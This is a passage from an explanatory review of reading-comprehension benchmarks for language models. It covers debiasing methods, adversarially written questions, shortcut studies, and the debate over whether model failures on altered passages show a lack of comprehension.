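The tailored version gives the best result, gaining nine points on AddSent and losing almost five on ordinary questions. But it uses the fact that the distractors never repeat a number or pronoun from the question, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the strength of the penalty by looking at test scores. The plain product with ordinary word overlap, which has neither advantage, gained about two points on AddSent and lost slightly more on ordinary questions. Training directly on varied distractors works far better on this test, but it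 requires knowing what the distractors will look like.

The method also helped when the shortcut was answer type. Clark and colleagues removed questions about locations from TriviaQA's training data, then tested the model on those questions. A model that learns from the remaining data which entity types are usually correct will tend to avoid places. The bias-only model saw only the entity type of each word. Exact match on the location questions rose from 41.2 to 44.4 with the plain product and to 47.8 with the learned-mixin and penalty. When they removed questions about people instead, it rose from 39.7 to 40.6 and 44.4 respectively.

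The learned-mixin worked almost perfectly against position bias. Ko and colleagues trained BERT on questions whose answers were in the first sentence, using a bias-only model that favours that sentence. The plain product raised F1 from 37.5 to only 42.2, while the learned-mixin raised it to 81.6. The strength of the bias-only model probably explains the difference. With the bias-only model as they defined it, the plain product multiplies the probability of words in the first sentence by about 2.7. The learned-mixin raised this factor to an average power of 7.42, which makes it about 1,700. On the full SQuAD training set, neither method changed BERT's score by more than 0.3 points.

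All these results depend on knowing the shortcut in advance and building a model of it. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by replacing the bias-only model with an ordinary weak model. The weak model trains on the same data, with no cues specified in advance, and the main model then trains in a product of experts with it. This assumes that a weak model learns mostly shortcuts. It may also learn legitimate skills, and the product of experts would then weaken the main model's training signal for those too.

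### Questions written to beat a model

Product-of-experts training uses the shortcut questions already in a dataset, whereas Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected new questions that resist shortcuts. Crowdworkers wrote questions on SQuAD passages and highlighted the answers while a model trained on SQuAD tried to answer. A question entered the dataset only if the model's answer had an F1 of 40 or less against the worker's. The researchers did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, collecting 12,000 questions for each. Together these questions make up AdversarialQA.

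The workers beat BiDAF on 59% of attempts and RoBERTa on 44%. Their questions are harder to answer by matching words or answer types. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions that beat RoBERTa. Fewer of the answers are dates, names or numbers.

The table shows RoBERTa's scores on each set after different kinds of training. The human scores come from people who did not write the questions.

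| RoBERTa's training data | SQuAD | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 that beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 that beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| All of SQuAD, plus those that beat RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| All four sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
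| Human F1 | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Training only on the questions that RoBERTa got wrong lowers the SQuAD score by more than ten points. Adding those questions to the SQuAD training data does not lower the SQuAD score, and it raises the score on the questions RoBERTa got wrong from 26.7 to 45.9. Questions that a weak model got wrong are almost as useful for this purpose as those that a strong model got wrong. When trained on all four sets, RoBERTa scores within five points of people on the questions BiDAF got wrong, but remains 21 points behind them on the questions RoBERTa got wrong.

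Some of the difficulty is specific to the model the workers faced. By design, that copy of RoBERTa got none of its own test questions exactly right, but a copy that Bartolo and colleagues retrained on the same SQuAD data from a different random starting point got 16% right. The gains in the table are much larger than this effect can explain, since the 26.7 for SQuAD training already comes from retrained models.

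The benefit also carries over to questions from other sources. RoBERTa trained on the questions that beat BiDAF scored 66.9 on a selection from Natural Questions, compared with 62.8 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions. On span questions from DROP, it scored 55.4 compared with 39.4. Natural Questions is the more independent test, because DROP's questions were also screened using BiDAF.

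Small networks may not benefit at all from training on hard questions alone. After training on 10,000 questions it had previously answered wrongly, BiDAF scored 11.6 on new questions of that kind and 20.9 on SQuAD. After training on 10,000 SQuAD questions instead, it scored 15.7 and 54.3 respectively. It improved a little on the hard sets when trained on them together with all of SQuAD. Hard questions alone evidently give BiDAF too little to start from, whereas BERT and RoBERTa already have knowledge of language from pre-training.

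### Does removing one shortcut strengthen another?

A model that loses one shortcut might rely more on the others. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, tested this with seven features of SQuAD questions, including the answer's position, its distance from the nearest question word, the number of words the question and passage share, and the number of entities of the right type.

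For each feature, they split the validation questions into two groups, one where the shortcut should help and one where it should not. They repeatedly drew samples of 800 questions from each group, calculated exact match on each sample and took the range containing the middle 95% of scores. Prediction bias, their measure of reliance on the shortcut, is the gap between the two ranges, or zero if they overlap. For example, if a model scores between 83 and 87 on one group and between 74 and 79 on the other, its prediction bias is 83 − 79 = 4 points.

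They applied three remedies to BERT, targeting one feature at a time. Resampling repeats the rarer kind of question in the training data until both kinds are equally common. The learned-mixin is the method described above. Confidence regularisation trains the model to be less certain about questions that a biased model solves. Only resampling reduced reliance on the targeted feature every time. The learned-mixin reduced it most on average, but often lowered ordinary accuracy.

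Reliance on the other features tended to rise. Where each remedy worked best on its target, the other biases increased by an average of 0.31 for confidence regularisation, 0.38 for resampling and 0.6 for the learned-mixin. If these figures are points of exact match, as elsewhere in the study, the increases are small. They justify checking several shortcuts after treating one, but they do not show that models simply replace one shortcut with another.

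The study's results on other datasets matter more, because researchers often judge a remedy by whether it improves scores on data from a new source. When Mikula and colleagues used confidence regularisation against the distance shortcut, average F1 on three other datasets rose by 2.8 points, but BERT's reliance on distance also rose, by 1.1 points. The improvement therefore did not come from removing that shortcut.

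Reading-comprehension datasets share shortcuts, so a model can do well on a new dataset by using a shortcut it learned from another. Researchers trained the larger RoBERTa model on several datasets and used SQuAD questions to measure how much it relied on each feature. Every bias it learned from SQuAD also appeared after training on at least one other dataset, and training on TriviaQA made all of them stronger. Only the model trained on AdversarialQA had a smaller bias than the SQuAD model on every feature where the SQuAD model's bias exceeded the human level. This supports the view that training on questions written to beat a model, as AdversarialQA's were, reduces reliance on several shortcuts at once.

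The human level comes from comparing SQuAD's annotators with one another in the same way. It was considerable only for answer length, probably because people disagree more about where a long answer begins and ends. This partly answers the objection that questions on which matching works are easier. If they were much easier for people too, the annotators should have shown a larger gap on those features. But people find most SQuAD questions easy, so a difference in difficulty could be too small to see in their scores yet still affect a model.

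Mikula and colleagues also tested two models trained on many tasks, without fine-tuning them separately on SQuAD. Flan-T5, whose training covered more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, had an average bias close to the human level. T0, whose training excluded SQuAD, relied on the shortcuts more than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD did. Training on many tasks therefore does not reliably remove shortcuts, even when it excludes the benchmark that contains them.

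## Whether these failures show a lack of comprehension

Retraining can change how a model answers questions, but it does not settle whether the model understood the passages before or afterwards. Many researchers treat failures on changed questions and passages as evidence that it did not. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A reader who understands a passage keeps the same answer when the wording changes and revises it when the meaning changes.
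2. Models with high benchmark scores fail to do this.
3. Their scores therefore do not show that they understand the passages.

The first premise implies that a reader who understands the Marn passage will still answer 1936 if "It opened to traffic in 1936" becomes "Cars and lorries first crossed the river on it in 1936". The reader will change the answer to 1938 if the sentence instead becomes "It opened to pedestrians in 1936 and to traffic in 1938".

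### A weaker and a stronger conclusion

The conclusion is about the score's value as evidence and does not settle what the models understand, but writers often claim more. Ho and colleagues describe a study that took information from models' correct answers and asked for it again in a different form. They say it found that the models "lack real comprehension skills". Failing such questions is good evidence of gaps in a model's understanding, but it does not show that the model understands nothing.

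Suppose that 90% of systems that understand passages would score above 90 on a benchmark, and that 10% of systems that don't would too. A score above 90 then multiplies the odds that a system understands by nine (0.9/0.1). If researchers find shortcuts in the benchmark and raise their estimate of the second figure to 60%, the same score multiplies the odds by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6). The score is then weak evidence of comprehension, but it is not evidence against it. Evidence against comprehension has to come from the failures on changed passages, and these count only to the extent that a reader who understood the passages would have avoided them.

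It is hard to say how a system without comprehension could score above 90. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) built a system that resembles the mechanical reader and returns only named entities. Its F1 on SQuAD was 26.7, while BERT's is 91.8. Fewer than half of SQuAD's answers are named entities, which explains part of the gap, but BERT must still have learned far more than this rule. A critic who thinks BERT's score requires no comprehension has to suppose that it learned a much larger collection of rules, and it becomes harder to say what such a collection lacks as it grows.

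Ray Choudhury and colleagues also point out that understanding comes in degrees, and that teachers routinely speak of partial understanding. A model could match each date to its event and still miss the word "almost".

### Do people who understand always pass?

Reading researchers test people on both halves of the first premise. In the Sentence Verification Technique, readers finish a text and then judge sentences against it. They should accept a paraphrase and reject a sentence that changes part of the meaning. *Middle-schoolers’ reading and lexical-semantic processing depth in response to digital and print* describes a version adapted for schoolchildren. The technique produces a graded score of how well someone understood the text, so a few errors do not prove that a child understood nothing.

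Competent readers make such errors too. Erickson and Mattson showed in 1981 that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. This is an example of overstability, because people give the same answer even though replacing "Noah" with "Moses" makes the question unanswerable. People also skim to save effort, as Ray Choudhury and colleagues note, and superficial cues can mislead even capable students.

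People can also answer reading questions without the text. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) tested college students on the reading section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, with the passages removed. In two experiments with 197 students, scores stayed well above chance. Students who did well without the passages tended to score high on the verbal part of the real SAT, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. They concluded that scores on this section depend substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

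FairTest, a group critical of the SAT, gives figures from a 1994 follow-up study by Katz and Lautenschlager in its *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002). Without the passages, students correctly answered 36% of the questions from the old SAT and 43% of those from its successor, the SAT-I. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%. With the same correction for guessing as for BERT on RACE, the students could solve about 29% of the new test without the passages and about 20% of the old one, which is close to BERT's share of RACE.

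Students who answered SAT reading questions without the passages used fairly sophisticated methods. In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) asked verbally able students in eight secondary schools how they had chosen their answers. Most often, the students had looked for answers consistent with the other questions, or had reconstructed the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions. These two strategies also worked best. According to Education Week (1994), the 350 students scored above chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had the passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions.

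Researchers disagreed about what this meant for the test. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that students guessed better when they saw more questions about the same missing passage. They argued that students look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, so a correlation between scores with and without it is not evidence of a bad test. However, according to FairTest's summary of a 1991 study by Katz's group, mixing up the questions did not significantly lower scores, which suggests that the students relied on more than hints from neighbouring questions.

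In 1994, Freedle and Kostin had also compared 65 features, 46 of the passages and 19 of the questions. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from Katz's group, the passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question features explained little. This is good evidence that the passage matters to people who have it. Students may still be able to answer many questions without it, and *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* classed more than 60% of the new test's questions as flawed.

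Both sides of the SAT debate were arguing about the test, and neither concluded that the students could not read. The students who guessed best were often the ones with the highest verbal scores. Likewise, a model's success without the passage is a reason to distrust the question, but it is not in itself a sign that the model lacks comprehension. The SAT studies do not address the first premise, however, because they did not change the meaning of a passage and check whether students changed their answers.

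Critics of the models can accept all this and reply that people make fewer errors of this kind, and different ones. Jia and Liang's distractors, for example, lowered people's scores far less than the models', and far fewer of the human errors came from the added sentence. The premise then becomes that a reader who understands makes no more errors than competent people do on the same changed items.

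That version is much easier to defend, but it needs a human score for every test, and many of the studies have none. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds and machines against an inflated idea of human competence. The Moses question helps correct this habit because people often answer "two", an answer that could be presented as evidence of shallow reading if a model gave it.

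### Competence and performance

Someone can also understand a text and fail to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, approaches this problem with the distinction linguists make between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin does not know the language.

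The difference between performance and competence matters when the two groups being compared work under different constraints. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float, so poor motor control probably hides what they know. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, but when researchers taught one of them sign language instead, it still failed to learn the grammar, which is better evidence that the competence is missing.

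Firestone's examples involving machines come from image classification. In one, image-recognition networks labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would never give such labels unprompted, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose among labels from that list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

Some failures on reading-comprehension tests have explanations other than a lack of comprehension. Models trained on SQuAD 1.1 have to answer every question, even a one-word question, so the fact that they answer one is not evidence about whether they understand it. Newer models' sensitivity to typing errors and stray spaces may also have another explanation, since an extra space can break a word into different tokens even though a person sees nearly the same word. A model can also fail because it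 has trouble finding the right sentence in a long document, even if it could understand that sentence.

These explanations work less well for changes such as "almost curled in". Schlegel and colleagues gave their models short passages and asked them only to name a player, and people did well under the same conditions. A defender of the models can point out that a BERT model did very well after training on altered reports. Similarly, Firestone describes image networks that relied on texture until researchers trained them on pictures in which only shape was informative. He concludes that the networks had been able to use shape all along, but their original training had not required it.

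Success after retraining is good evidence that a type of network can learn the task. It is little evidence that a particular model was already competent, because retraining changes what the model can do, just as lessons can teach Mandarin to someone who didn't know it before.

### Which models fail, and by how much?

The second premise looks true for changes of meaning in the encoders of 2018 to 2020. It looks false, or nearly so, for close paraphrases and the stronger models of 2025. Distractors still mislead some newer models, but the two estimates for Gemini 2.5 Pro are too far apart to establish how badly. There are too few results to judge the strongest models of 2026.

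Some of the measured drops in accuracy come from questions that the changes made faulty. A critic who claims that a model lacks comprehension therefore has to name the model and the change, show that people can still answer the changed questions, and say how large a drop counts as failure.

### Blaming the benchmark

One rival account blames the benchmark. Linzen, whom Ray Choudhury and colleagues quote, wrote in 2020 that models cannot discern what a dataset's designers intended, so they reproduce whatever statistical patterns the data contain. On this view, a model that matches words has learned what its training rewarded. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 and SWAG could not adequately test seven skills for understanding relations between parts of a text, such as cause and condition.

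People who hold this view accept that the scores do not show comprehension, but they object to the conclusion that the models lack it. They argue that a test that does not require a skill cannot show that the skill is missing, just as the SAT questions could not show that students were unable to read.

The account is weaker when a tester has changed the passage so that the answer does depend on the skill. A fine-tuned model's failure can still be attributed to its training data, which seldom rewarded the skill. That explanation is harder to defend for general language models, because no single benchmark has shaped how they read.

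### Saying what comprehension is

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that benchmark makers wrongly collect convenient or difficult questions without first deciding what a reader should get from the text. For stories, Dunietz and colleagues propose a "template of understanding" with four kinds of question: where things are, what happens when, how one event leads to another, and why the characters act as they do. In the RACE story about the girl and the letter, the last kind would include why she really sent it back. Ho and colleagues report that in a pilot experiment, the pre-trained model XLNet did worse on questions written from the template.

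The proposal makes disagreements easier to settle, because people who dispute whether a model understood a story can at least agree on what it should be able to answer. But it does not specify how the model must find the answers. Ray Choudhury and colleagues object that a shallow rule that happened to fit the template's questions would pass.

Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, take their definition from psychology. They use Walter Kintsch's theory, in which readers build up three levels of representation:

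- The surface structure consists of the words and their grammar.
- The textbase contains the statements that the text makes, such as that the bridge opened in 1936. Reaching it already requires working out what "it" refers to.
- The situation model combines those statements with background knowledge. For the Marn passage, it might include that the bridge took about five years to build and that nobody drove across it in 1933.

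On this account, many benchmark questions test only the first two levels. A good test would measure the situation model with questions that no shortcut solves. For example, no sentence in the passage matches the question "Could a lorry have crossed the Marn bridge in 1933?"

In 2025, Xiao and colleagues turned a related psychological account into tests for language models. The models had to find the sentences that support an answer, fill gaps in a document with the right sentences, place subheadings correctly and pick out the key sentences. The full set has 4,682 items. They conclude that none of the four models they tested reached an expert's level, and that all four might reach correct answers through a flawed process. They also found that the models handle local information better than a document as a whole, as people do.

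This is one of the more direct recent statements of the sceptical case. They argue that comprehension matters in practice because people who use a model for legal or medical questions often cannot check its answers. But the tests still measure outputs, so a model that names the right supporting sentence may have found it after settling on an answer. Experts can also reasonably disagree about which sentences of a document are the key ones.

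### Right answers from the right information

Ray Choudhury and colleagues add the process to the definition. They doubt that "understanding" is a useful word for machines at all and propose criteria for human-level competence at a task instead:

- The system performs the task correctly.
- It relies mainly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant.
- It keeps doing so when the data change in ways that would not trouble such a speaker.

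The second criterion allows for discoveries. A medical system could rely on an unknown interaction between drugs, because experts would accept it once they saw it. It could not rely on a chance correlation with film release dates. The third criterion excludes a system that has only memorised the right method for certain examples.

They tested five encoders on two skills. The first was comparison, as in "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?" They replaced the comparing word with its opposite, so "earlier" became "later" and the other film became the answer. The second was coreference, or working out which person or thing an expression refers to. In one passage, the composer Górecki says he had an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person with that aunt. In the edited passage, the aunt's nephew is named Mike Wazowski, so the answer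 changes to Wazowski. They wrote 100 such edits by hand.

| F1 | Coreference, original | Coreference, edited | Comparison, original | Opposite word seen in training | Opposite word not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT (large) | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT (base) | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT (medium) | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
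| BERT (small) | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

Four of the five models handled familiar opposites well. The last column gives scores for comparison words that were absent from the training data, and all the models except the smallest scored much lower there. The researchers conclude that the models had learned particular words rather than the general idea of comparison.

That seems too strong for RoBERTa. A model that ignored the unfamiliar word would repeat its original answer and score close to zero, and one that picked a film at random would score about 50. RoBERTa's score of 77.2 suggests that it often inferred the new word's meaning, probably from pre-training. The smaller models scored much closer to chance. All five models did considerably worse on coreference after the edits, but they can be compared only with each other because there is no human score on the edited passages.

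Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested the second criterion by measuring which words influenced each answer. They used integrated gradients and occlusion, which hides a word and records how much the model's score changes. They then checked how often the expected words, such as "earlier", had more influence than other words when the model also passed the edited question.

Integrated gradients and occlusion gave opposite results. On comparison questions, integrated gradients showed the expected pattern in 86% of cases for the smallest BERT and 34% for RoBERTa, while occlusion showed it in 16% and 67%. Integrated gradients may be unreliable here, but the smallest BERT may have depended heavily on the right words because it had memorised what to do with "earlier", "first" and "older". It got 87% of the original questions right when they contained one of those words, and only 28% of the others.

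The second criterion is therefore difficult to apply with current methods, and it may matter less than it seems to. Knowing that a model uses the right information gives us reason to expect correct answers on new kinds of text, but the third criterion tests for those directly. If a model kept answering correctly after every change that people can handle, an unusual internal method would be a weak reason to deny that it had understood.

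### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) would deny that these systems comprehend text, but on grounds other than these failures. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that relation.

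Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They illustrate this with two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies in one person's place. It can keep up small talk for a long time. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are and cannot help.

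This argument supports the conclusion about benchmark scores without the second premise. On this view, even a model that passed every test of paraphrase and changed meaning would have learned only patterns in text. The bear example does suggest that the lack of meaning should eventually show up in behaviour. A current language model can give sensible advice about bears, but its training text contains plenty of such advice, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from.

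Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* that a word's meaning depends largely on its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts. People understand many words that refer to nothing they could point at. Researchers have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether they relate to one another in the right way, because they can't determine this from the training data or the training objective. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning.

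Reading-comprehension benchmarks mostly test conceptual role, the kind of meaning that Piantadosi and Hill describe. The Marn question, for example, depends on how building a bridge relates to opening it, and a reader can answer it without having seen a bridge. If conceptual role is a large part of meaning, tests that change the meaning of a passage provide reasonable evidence about comprehension. If Bender and Koller are right, no such test is enough to show comprehension in a system trained on text alone. Their argument applies less clearly to models that also learn from images, since Bender and Koller allow that data connected to the world could supply some of what text lacks.

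### Human tests for language models

Another approach is to give models the tests that people take. *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans* (2025) makes one of the stronger recent claims in the models' favor. GPT-4 and people did not differ significantly on the Discourse Comprehension Test, which uses short stories, and the paper preliminarily concludes that GPT-4 at least matched human performance. Both scored so high that the test left little room for a difference, so the paper also reviews GPT-4's published results on harder passages, from the reading sections of three admissions tests, including the SAT. OpenAI had reported no special training for these tests and had checked for contamination.

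Those checks do not address the problem Katz and colleagues found, which is that students can answer some SAT reading questions without the passages. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any student has read. Its score with the passages would be better evidence of reading if its score without them were also reported.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) question more generally whether passing a test shows that a model understands. Tests work for people because people who misunderstand a concept tend to do so in a limited number of familiar ways, and examiners write questions that catch those misunderstandings. A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does and still pass. Their evidence is about understanding concepts rather than passages. In one case, a model correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then completed a poem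 with a word that did not rhyme.

Examiners could address both doubts by changing the meaning of the test passages and asking the same questions again. A model that relied on background knowledge or on the wording of the options would tend to repeat its old answers. Students could take the changed test too.
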